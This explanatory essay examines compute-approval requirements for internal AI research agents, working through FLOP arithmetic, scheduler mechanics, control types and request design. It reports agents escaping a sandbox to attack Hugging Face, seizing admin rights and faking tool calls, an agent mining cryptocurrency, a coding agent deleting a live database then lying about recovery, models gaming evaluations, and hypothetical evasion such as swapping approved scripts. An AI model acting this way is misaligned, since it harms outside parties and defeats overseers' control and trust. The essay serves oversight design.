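# Requiring AI systems to ask permission before using more than a set amount of compute

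## What compute is and how AI agents come to spend it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example by writing code, running it and using the result to choose the next step. Companies that develop AI now have agents do some of their research. This research uses a lot of compute because testing an idea about AI models often means training one.

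An organisation can let its agents use compute freely up to a point and require them to ask before using more. For example, an agent may use up to 1,000 GPU-hours on a task. To use more, it must send a request and wait until an authorised reviewer agrees. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip on which most AI work runs, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use, or reserved, for one hour. The allowance therefore covers eight chips for about five days, or a thousand chips for one hour. The rule is an approval requirement, and the 1,000 GPU-hours are its approval threshold.

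### Units, and what each one misses

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and argue that it is easy to measure, report and verify. That is true within any one unit, but people use several, and two jobs that look equal in one unit can differ tenfold in another.

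The most basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A total in FLOP measures the work done regardless of the chip, which makes it the natural unit for comparing training runs across companies and years. However, it counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, though many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. Engineers usually estimate the total rather than measure it directly, using either the size of the model and the amount of data or the hardware time.

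FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate. A chip's data sheet gives its peak rate, and the peak of a cluster (many chips that work as one system) is the sum of its chips' peaks. The peak measures capacity, so it is the same whether the chips are idle or busy.

Cluster software records GPU-hours, so they are the easiest unit to write into a rule. But they don't measure how fast a chip is or whether it did any work. Nvidia's A100 chip has about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of its successor, the H100, so 1,000 GPU-hours allow much less computation on an A100 than on an H100. A chip reserved for a program that has crashed and hung also adds GPU-hours at the full rate.

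Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. They are a suitable unit for measuring the compute used to run a model, but each token takes far more compute on a large model than on a small one. A token count also leaves out the compute used by the agent's tools and the jobs they start. An instruction to start a job takes perhaps a hundred tokens, whether the job needs one chip or ten thousand.

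Money is a common measure for chips, tokens and storage, and every manager understands it. But prices change for reasons unrelated to computation, and a company that owns its chips receives no invoice for using them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report of November 2026, values its researchers' use of agents at the list prices that outside customers pay. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day in October, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. OpenAI's own cost could be much lower.

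Converting hardware time into FLOP takes one further number, the utilisation: the share of its peak rate that a chip actually achieves, given that it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and a utilisation of 40%, a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned training run. In an hour it does

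10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

The rest is multiplication.

| Use of chips | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for 1 hour | 1 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 8 chips for 125 hours (the allowance in the example) | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 chips for a day | 24,000 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 10,000 chips for 29 days | about 7 million | 10^25 |

The last row, 10^25 FLOP, is the scale of a large training run and a legal threshold in the EU's AI Act. The agent's allowance is about one seven-thousandth of that. The conversions between GPU-hours and FLOP assume 40% utilisation. At 20%, the 10^25 FLOP run would take about 14 million GPU-hours.

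### Running the agent and running its experiments

An agent uses compute to run its own model, token by token, and to run the jobs it launches. A rule that counts only one of these can leave out most of the total.

Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token. In many large models, these are only a fraction of the total. This estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

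Suppose the agent's model has 100 billion active parameters and the agent processes 20 million tokens during a task, a generous amount. The task takes 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or just under 3 GPU-hours at the utilisation assumed above.

Now suppose the agent is asked to find out whether a new mixture of training data makes models better, and it trains one fairly small model to see. The model has 7 billion parameters and trains on 140 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2, because after each forward pass through the network the computer must also work backward to calculate how to adjust every parameter. The total is 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^11 ≈ 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 4,100 GPU-hours, or 64 chips for 64 hours.

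The experiment takes nearly 1,500 times as much compute as the agent that ordered it, even though the agent's model is 14 times as large as the one being trained. This is because even a modest training run processes billions of tokens, while an agent processes millions. Models also tend to use chips less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. If the agent's model ran at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, it would need 28 GPU-hours, and the experiment would still need about 150 times as many.

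Some tasks are exceptions because they involve no heavy experiments or a great many agents, and these affect how a rule should count compute. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens. If OpenAI's model had 100 billion active parameters, like the hypothetical one above, this would have taken 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 18,000 GPU-hours, though the actual model may be larger or smaller. Split among 10,000 agents, that is less than 2 GPU-hours each. No agent would have reached a threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours per agent, although the group would have used about 18 times that amount.

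The gap between agents and experiments also shrinks when measured in money. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the data experiment's 4,100 GPU-hours cost about $10,000, less than half the list price of one day's agent use by OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher. Token prices have to cover idle servers, model development and a profit margin as well as the computation itself, and one researcher may run many agents. Experiments usually account for most of the FLOP and chip time, but it is much less certain that they account for most of the spending.

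### From a decision to the chips

The data experiment illustrates how a line of text from a language model can occupy 64 chips for almost three days. The arrangement below is typical of a research cluster, though details and team names differ between companies.

An agent's use of compute begins with a researcher, who is responsible for the task. She may specify the experiment down to the number of chips, or ask only for a better data mixture and leave the rest open. In the second case, the agent's model decides what to train, how large to make it and how long to train it. At this stage, the agent's model has only produced text.

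Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. For example, a call might submit a training script to run on 64 chips with a time limit of 72 hours. The model cannot carry out the request itself. The software around it reads the call, checks whether the agent may use that tool, and executes it. The team that maintains this software can add other checks at this step. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses an automated monitor for this. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on figures the company published in September 2026, every agent action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform passes through the monitor before execution. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

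The request then goes to the scheduler under either the researcher's own account or one the company has set up for agents. Whoever manages accounts and access rights, usually a security team, therefore decides what the agent can use. If the agent uses the researcher's account, the cluster cannot easily distinguish her jobs from the agent's.

The scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run on a shared cluster, when, and on how many chips. The infrastructure team owns the scheduler and its settings. The scheduler compares the request with the limits for that account or project, queues the job, and reserves 64 chips once they are free. The program then runs until it finishes, crashes or reaches its time limit. The machines it runs on belong to the company or to a cloud provider that rents them out. Meanwhile, the agent reads the logs. It may stop the run early, restart it, or submit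 the next one.

An agent can also start other agents to do parts of its task. These sub-agents make their own tool calls, and each call can put another job in the queue. The researcher who set the task may see only the first agent.

The data experiment's 4,100 GPU-hours exceed the allowance of 1,000, so under the example rule this agent would have had to ask permission. The request has to come before the scheduler reserves the chips, because GPU-hours start accruing at that point.

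Agents do perform these steps, with uneven results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that running an experiment can be as simple as running the code, but that large experiments require someone to spread the work efficiently over many machines and watch for signs of failure. According to OpenAI's November report, its agents working without human help succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. A failed launch may still use compute.

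### How much research agents now do

These agents work mostly out of public view. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first.

Anthropic's own figures give an idea of the scale. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. It also reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February.

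"Leads" means level 4 on a scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). As Pistillo and colleagues explain it, the AI at level 4 completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve what it produces. Anthropic reports no work at level 5. It estimated the shares from internal records such as Slack messages, so the 26% depends on how staff wrote about their work, and it does not measure compute.

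OpenAI's research organisation logged 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday, according to figures from the company's November publication cited by Pistillo and colleagues. An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running. The publication's September predecessor, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that agents' total running time was below total human labour before June and had reached 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by mid-August. A Russian news article on the November figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

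The figure of 5.7 agent workdays measures running time, not output, so it doesn't equal the work of 5.7 extra researchers. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People at OpenAI also set the research priorities and decided whether to scale a system up, at least as of the September report. Such figures have had little outside checking. Pistillo and colleagues note that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, which the evaluation organisation METR carried out at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much compute went to safety work was dropped partway through.

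These figures also don't show how much compute the agents control. An agent overseeing a large training run counts the same as one correcting a typo, whether the figures count agents or hours. The figure that matters for a threshold is how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, which Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report. Anthropic has published related figures. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work, and for AI-driven research the share was about 12%. To calculate the second figure, Anthropic must already have some way of separating the compute used for AI-driven research from the rest.

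### Rules from inside and from outside

Internal compute governance is an organisation's own rules and controls on who or what may use its compute, and for what purpose. External compute governance consists of the rules that governments or international bodies set for compute, such as legal thresholds for training runs, reporting duties for cloud providers and export controls on chips.

The approval requirement is internal, and developers already control their own compute in other ways. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, OpenAI restricted the model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the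 drop, so the total changed little.

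## The argument for controlling compute, premise by premise

OpenAI restricted Astra because of evidence about that one model. An approval requirement applies to every agent, including agents that nobody has reason to suspect, so it needs a more general argument. The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the worst things an internal agent could do, such as starting an unauthorised training run or a large group of unmonitored agents, need a lot of compute.
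2. An organisation can measure and withhold compute more easily than it can judge an agent's intentions.
3. Human attention is scarce, so people should spend it on the largest uses.
4. Asking beforehand prevents losses that later detection can only record.

If all four premises hold, a company should make its agents ask before they use a lot of compute. The claims about dangerous uses, measurement and attention are reasons to watch compute rather than something else, but a company that accepted only those three could settle for a good alarm. The claim about asking beforehand is the reason to require permission instead.

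### A proposal that stops at detection

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) makes a case for watching agents' compute. The paper came out of a two-day workshop where the Safe AI Forum brought together 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. The workshop started from a red line that an international group of scientists had proposed in Beijing a year earlier: no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval.

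The participants generally agreed on two thresholds, defined by AI ability rather than amounts of compute. AI agents reach Threshold One when they automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

AI crosses Threshold Two when agents can improve themselves or other AI systems to the point of catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using little compute and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper acknowledges that AI may never cross this threshold, and it describes both thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action.

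The thresholds come with four recommendations. Before Threshold One, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and have robust tools to detect agents that egregiously misuse compute. Before Threshold Two, they should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to stop anyone, including their own agents, from stealing critical AI software.

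The recommendation on compute covers training, experiments and large amounts of inference (running a trained model). A developer should know, for example, if agents are training models without authorisation or using excessive inference to research ways around safety measures. The paper suggests monitoring, internal security, limits on compute for experiments, and control protocols, which are procedures for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. These tools should withstand models that deliberately try to defeat them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. The developer should also have a plan to restrict suspicious agents and, if necessary, shut them down.

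Compute limits are thus one item in a list, with no amount specified and no procedure for exceeding them. Detection is also a weaker requirement than prior approval. A company meets the recommendation if its tools uncover an unauthorised training run on the second day, even though the agent has had two days of training by then. The recommendation is even weaker than the red line the workshop started from, which does require approval. Twenty people from different countries and professions may simply have found it easier to agree on detection.

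### How much compute the worst cases need

Agents can misuse compute only if they have access to it, and agents working inside an AI developer often do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal systems can have permissions that a company never gives to external ones, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. Clymer and colleagues worry that agents could divert compute meant for experiments to unmonitored research. Such agents might look for ways past the company's monitors, contaminate training data, or copy themselves to other machines.

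An agent that wanted to build a more capable successor in secret would need a lot of chips, just as AI companies do to make progress. Pistillo and colleagues call compute a clear gating factor. They cite an interview with the researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people and a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than today's companies do. An agent could not fit a training run of 10^25 FLOP into an allowance of 1,000 GPU-hours.

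The "little compute" in the definition of Threshold Two may be a large amount. Clymer and colleagues define it as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. If that training uses 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP, about 700,000 times the allowance in the example. Dangerous self-improvement might need far less than the ceiling, but if it needed close to that much, a compute limit would be hard to evade.

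The premise is weaker for training that starts from an existing model. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a fairly small amount of new data, and it can change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of new text needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 42 GPU-hours at the utilisation assumed earlier. An agent could do this more than twenty times without asking permission.

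A threshold would also miss some groups of agents. At the rate estimated earlier for the Navier–Stokes agents, 100 agents would use about 180 GPU-hours in 88 hours. A hundred capable agents working unobserved for that long could do considerable damage, and the example rule would let them run without asking permission even if it counted their compute together. Pistillo and colleagues quote an assessment by METR that internal agents plausibly have the means, motive and opportunity for "small rogue deployments", meaning copies of a model that run outside the company's control. Building a new frontier model or running thousands of agents takes a lot of compute, but altering an existing model or running a hundred agents may not.

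### Harm from little compute

Much of the harm an agent could do needs hardly any compute, or only compute the agent already has. Clymer and colleagues give many of the examples themselves. An agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment, put bugs into code to delay research, or plant dangerous goals in the synthetic text on which the company trains its next model. A model that checks another model's behaviour could fail to report what it finds. Writing a false line in a results file takes only a few tokens. If the planted text goes into the company's next large training run, the company's staff approve the run and the company provides the compute.

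An incident in July 2026 supports the objection. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI itself had launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were already running on compute that staff had provided, and the group carried on even though some had nearly used up their individual task budgets. If there had been a limit on the tests as a whole, staff would only have been asked to approve what OpenAI calls routine testing.

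Defenders of an approval requirement can reply that it is one safeguard among several. Stix and colleagues recommend layering safeguards for internal deployment in general. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but the next slice may stop a threat that gets through. On this view, code review and checks on training data should deal with sabotage, network isolation with break-ins, and the approval requirement with large runs.

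The reply is good, but it narrows the argument's conclusion. Of the worst things an agent could do, the rule now protects only against those that need a large new allocation of compute. It also doesn't stop leaders from misusing the compute themselves, since they can approve their own requests. And layers help only if they fail separately, which OpenAI lists among the security lessons of the Hugging Face incident. If the same stolen password opens both the network controls and the compute quotas, both layers can fail together.

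### Counting chips and judging motives

Companies have no reliable way to find out what an agent is trying to do. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently when they do. Standard alignment tests, which look for harmful or unintended goals, recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus". If the tests miss a bad motive that researchers put there on purpose, passing them reveals little about a model whose motives nobody knows.

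Another way to judge an agent's intentions is to read the records of what it did and wrote, but this is slow. After the Hugging Face incident, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also faked tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts. Even so, the difficulty was largely the amount of material, as these agents had not hidden their motives very well. Many wrote openly in their reasoning that they were trying to cheat the test, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

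Compute is much easier to check, since adding up an account's GPU-hours takes one database query. It is also easier to withhold. An instruction not to start large jobs works only if the agent follows it, but an agent cannot train anything on chips the scheduler has not assigned to it.

This advantage depends on keeping the agent from controlling the system that enforces the quota. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in another OpenAI evaluation gained administrator rights over the software that manages a cloud cluster. An administrator can usually change each account's usage limits, though OpenAI does not report that the agents did this.

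A company's records also cover only its own machines. During the July attack, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and on a machine rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. None of this use would have counted toward a limit at OpenAI, though the agents seem to have wanted these machines more for access and information than for computing power.

A more basic difficulty is that the amount of compute used doesn't reveal its purpose. A test of a new data mixture and an unauthorised training run of the same size look alike in the scheduler's records. Whoever reviews a request for 4,100 GPU-hours still has to decide whether the stated reason is the real one, which is the kind of judgement described as difficult in the premise. The approval requirement greatly reduces how often someone has to judge intentions, but it doesn't remove the need to do so.

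### Which uses deserve a person's time

People can look at only a tiny part of what agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the monitors' flag rate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts in total, so people read at most one in a million. At OpenAI, the monitors escalate between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' coding sessions for review.

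A company therefore needs some way to choose what people look at. The monitors flag for people whatever resembles misconduct, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. A compute threshold selects jobs by size instead. A threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours applies however innocent a job looks to a monitor, so it can lead a person to check a job that the monitor would have let through.

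The amount of compute a decision uses is a poor guide to its danger, though. Companies have often planned their largest training runs for months, and many people already watch them. Some of the decisions that most need a person use almost no compute. Pistillo and colleagues list decisions that companies might keep in human hands, including approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model, and weakening the oversight of agents. An agent can switch off a monitor by changing one line in a settings file. According to the same report, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

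The premise is sounder as the claim that people should give *some* of their attention to the largest uses. A compute threshold gives reviewers a short list of these uses without relying on a model's judgement, provided the threshold is high enough for them to keep up. The company needs other triggers for actions that are dangerous however little compute they use.

### The ROME case and asking beforehand

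The developers of ROME, an open-source AI agent for programming and similar work, report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that they discovered a misuse of compute only after it had happened. They were training ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to favor what scored well. During each attempt, or episode, the agent could use tools and run code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

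Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

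The developers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their system and training records. The unusual traffic coincided with particular training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic. It had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. In one case, the agent had connected a cloud machine to an outside address in a way that can let outsiders get past a firewall. It had also diverted GPU capacity to mining, which took compute away from training and raised the team's costs.

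The team responded mostly by changing what the model learned. They gathered logs from the whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They built a system that inserted security traps into ordinary programming tasks, and wrote examples of how to complete such tasks safely for later training. Their account of the response does not mention a limit on compute.

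The paper also doesn't give the number of GPUs, the duration or a sum of money. The agent may have used a few chips for an hour or a large part of the cluster for weeks. The match between alerts, episodes and logs is good evidence that the agent's own tool calls caused the traffic. It is much less clear why the agent made those calls. The paper calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning that it served some other goal, but doesn't identify that goal.

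ROME supports half of the premise about asking beforehand, since the mining was detected only after the GPU time was gone. However, an approval requirement might not have prevented it. The mining ran on chips the team had already allotted to training, so if the agent never requested more, a threshold on new requests would not have applied. The GPU-hours would not have looked wrong either, since mining and training add them at the same rate. Network traffic exposed the mining, and stricter control over which programs could run on the chips, or what they could connect to, would have had a better chance of preventing it.

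So asking first can prevent a loss only when the agent needs something new and the request gives the reviewer some reason to refuse. When both are true, approval has an advantage over an alarm if people hesitate, because the agent gets no further compute until someone decides to grant it, whereas after an alarm the run continues until someone decides to stop it. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI reported suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and they took the service offline. The evaluations resumed two days later, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)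 that the incident was one of several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on.

A run can continue for hours even when people respond promptly. In another incident at OpenAI, which Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the run ended two and a half hours after that. If it had occupied 1,000 chips, it would have used 2,500 GPU-hours in those two and a half hours, worth about $6,000 at the rent assumed earlier. That is a small expense for a large AI company, so wasted chip time alone is a weak reason to make agents ask first. The better reason is to prevent harm that the company cannot undo, such as the theft of a model or a break-in at another company.

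Requiring permission also slows work down. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude's sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Each approval adds to that wait, even though the great majority of requests are harmless, whereas an alarm causes a delay only when it goes off. Prior approval is worth the delay for a large training run with access to sensitive models, but probably not for a routine experiment that someone can stop and delete the next morning.

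### Cost, fair sharing and safety

The argument so far has been about safety, but organisations also limit compute to control costs and to share a cluster fairly. One rule can serve all three purposes for very large jobs, which are expensive, make other people wait and could do harm. For smaller or more unusual jobs, the three purposes call for different decisions.

| Case | To control cost | To share the cluster | For safety |
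|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wants to use idle company chips overnight | Allow, since the chips cost little extra | Allow, since nobody is waiting | Perhaps ask, since few people are watching |
| An agent wants 42 GPU-hours to fine-tune the model that monitors other agents | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| An agent wants 20,000 GPU-hours for a well-understood experiment | Ask | Ask if the cluster is busy | Less urgent |

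Fair sharing applies to services as well as chips, because agents can overload services that other people depend on. In early July 2026, heavy use by agents made OpenAI's internal store of software packages unavailable, and the investigation of that outage uncovered the administrator-level break-in. A control meant to keep a service running can therefore expose a safety problem, but only when the misbehaving agents also cause congestion.

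Controlling costs can work against safety. Monitoring an agent means running another model to read what it does, and if the company charges the tokens that model uses to the agent's budget, a team can save money by monitoring less. Safety research also needs compute. In the sample week that Anthropic reported, safety work's share of the compute for AI-driven research was about twice its share of all research compute. Cutting all AI-driven research by an equal percentage would therefore have taken more compute from safety work than spreading the same total saving evenly across all research.

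Controlling cost and preventing harm can also require opposite changes to the threshold over time. If the price of a GPU-hour halves, a company concerned only with cost can double the GPU-hours an agent may use without asking. A company concerned with safety may have to lower the limit, because better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous training run needs. A company with both concerns can set one limit in money and another in compute, and require approval when an agent reaches either.

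## What it means for an AI system to ask permission

Companies control compute with caps, quotas, alerts and logs, and with instructions in an agent's prompt, the text that sets out its task. These controls have very different effects on a job that needs too much compute, though people loosely call them all limits.

If the agent repeats the data experiment with about 170 billion tokens instead of 140 billion, the job takes about 5,000 GPU-hours, for example 100 chips for 50 hours.

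### One job under six kinds of control

| Control | How it works | What happens to the job | GPU-hours used without anyone's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement | The agent needs a reviewer's agreement to use more than 1,000 GPU-hours | It waits, and runs only if a reviewer agrees | 0 |
| Hard cap | Use stops at 1,000 GPU-hours, with no way to request more | It stops after 10 hours, a fifth of the way through | 1,000 |
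| Quota | The team may use 20,000 GPU-hours a month | It runs if the team has 5,000 left | 5,000 |
| Alert | A person gets a message at 1,000 GPU-hours | It keeps running until someone reads the message and stops it | 1,000, plus 100 for every hour of delay |
| Log | Software records each job for later reading | It runs to the end | 5,000 |
| Instruction in the prompt | The prompt tells the agent to ask before using more than 1,000 GPU-hours | It waits if the agent complies, and runs if not | 0 or 5,000 |

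A hard cap on compute works without anyone's attention, and an agent cannot get past it by arguing for an exception. But it blocks good experiments as well as bad ones. Some caps reject an oversized job when it is submitted, which at least avoids wasting 1,000 GPU-hours on a training run that would be stopped a fifth of the way through.

A quota is advance approval for an amount of compute rather than for a particular job. A manager who allows her team 20,000 GPU-hours a month does so without knowing about each job that will use them. Whether a job runs depends on how much the team has already used, so the same experiment might start on the 3rd of the month but not on the 28th.

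Telling an agent in its prompt to ask permission takes almost no effort, and it works exactly like an approval requirement as long as the agent follows the instruction. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the coding platform Replit did not follow its instructions. The agent was helping to build software for the business community SaaStr, and the user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. On the ninth day, it ran a destructive command on the live database and erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live system. An approval requirement that exists only in a prompt could fail in the same way, so software outside the agent's control has to hold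 the job until someone approves it.

A company can apply different controls to different actions. *Agent tool governance*, a documentation page from the software-development platform GitLab, describes a feature still in testing that lets an administrator set each of an agent's tools to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. Under Always Ask, the agent pauses and the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. Under Always Deny, the tool is hidden from the agent, so the agent can't ask to use it. By default, the agent can use tools that only read information without asking, but it must ask before using tools that write or delete.

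Permission rules based only on which tool an agent uses are too coarse for compute. An agent would submit a one-chip test and a 5,000 GPU-hour training run with the same tool, so the administrator would have to require approval for both or for neither. A compute threshold set between the two would require approval only for the training run.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which scientists use AI agents to build and run computations on shared research clusters. The gateway deliberately requires the user to confirm every submission of a workflow (a set of linked computing jobs), however small, even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands. In effect, the approval threshold is zero. This is manageable for a scientist who works with one agent and submits a workflow now and then, but it would be much harder for the OpenAI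 researchers who run sixteen agents at once.

### What goes into a request

A request should begin by naming the agent and the person it works for. In PegasusAI Studio, an agent runs under the user's own account and has no privileges that the user lacks, so the scheduler records its jobs as the user's. This makes someone answerable for every job, but a company whose rule applies only to agents also needs to know which jobs came from agents. If a sub-agent is asking, the request should also name the agent that started it. Otherwise a reviewer may mistake one large project for several unrelated requests.

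The AI system also states in its request what the compute is for. A useful purpose is specific, such as finding out whether a new mixture of training data lowers a 7-billion-parameter model's error on text it has not seen, and includes a sentence on why a smaller model would not settle the question. The reviewer can then compare the purpose with the code. "To improve the training data" is less useful because it could justify almost anything.

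The request needs two figures for compute, an estimate and a maximum. For this job they might be 5,000 and 6,000 GPU-hours, with the extra 1,000 allowing for a crash and a restart. The reviewer uses the estimate to judge whether the agent has understood the job, but grants the maximum. If the chips achieved half the expected utilisation, the run would need 10,000 GPU-hours. It would reach the maximum 60% of the way through, and the agent would have to ask again and explain what went wrong.

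The reviewer also needs the exact code and configuration, including the data, the model that training starts from, and any internet access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes something similar for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The software pauses the agent's action and shows a person the requester, the reason, the exact arguments, and a dry-run diff, which lists what the action would change. The proposal comes with no measured results, but a dry run is a good idea for training jobs too. A 15-minute dry run on eight GPUs uses 2 GPU-hours, shows that the code starts and reads the right data, and gives the agent a measured speed on which to base its estimate.

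The reviewer then approves the request, refuses it, grants part of it or asks a question. The company should record who decided, when and why.

### One approval for one job

Approving a goal permits much more than approving a job. If a reviewer agrees that the agent may look for a better data mixture, the agent still chooses the model, the data and the number of runs, and the reviewer has approved those choices without seeing them. UT Austin and Podala Narasimha both tie an approval to one exact action. They use a hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file or request. Changing even one character of the contents almost certainly changes the hash. Before the job starts, software compares the hash of what the reviewer saw with the hash of what the agent is about to run, and blocks the job if they differ.

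This is especially important for compute. An agent could get approval for the data experiment and then swap in a script that uses the same number of GPU-hours but trains a model to evade the company's monitors. Checking the hashes would reveal the swap even though the GPU-hours match.

The approval should also work only once. Otherwise the agent could run the approved job ten times and use 50,000 GPU-hours on one approval. In the UT Austin design, each approval contains a random number that the software marks as used at the first launch. The approval also expires after 15 minutes. That suits the slides' example of publishing a quiz, but a job on a busy cluster may queue for a day. A compute approval could last three days if the software rechecked the conditions once the chips were free, such as whether the data was unchanged and the researcher still wanted the result. If a condition no longer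 holds, the agent should prepare a new request.

Exact approval has a drawback in research, where first attempts often fail. OpenAI's agents, as reported earlier, manage only about a third of training launches without help. If a job runs out of memory, the agent may only need to process fewer examples at a time, but this changes the configuration and therefore the hash. A company could let the approval cover a short list of such changes, as long as the data, the starting model, the internet access and the maximum compute stay fixed. As the list grows, the reviewer comes closer to approving a goal rather than a specific job.

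A hash also covers only what the agent submitted. If a script downloads more code after it starts, its hash is the same whatever it downloads, so a reviewer should be reluctant to allow internet access for a job that doesn't need it.

When the job ends, the company needs a report that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. UT Austin recommends a receipt that records what a person approved, what effects the agent predicted and what effects the software observed. For the data experiment, the receipt would contain the GPU-hours from the scheduler, the hash of the code that ran, and the models and files the experiment produced. Reviewers can use these receipts when they consider the agent's next request. For example, an agent that regularly asks for 5,000 GPU-hours and uses 900 is either estimating badly or deliberately asking for more than it needs.

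### When nobody answers

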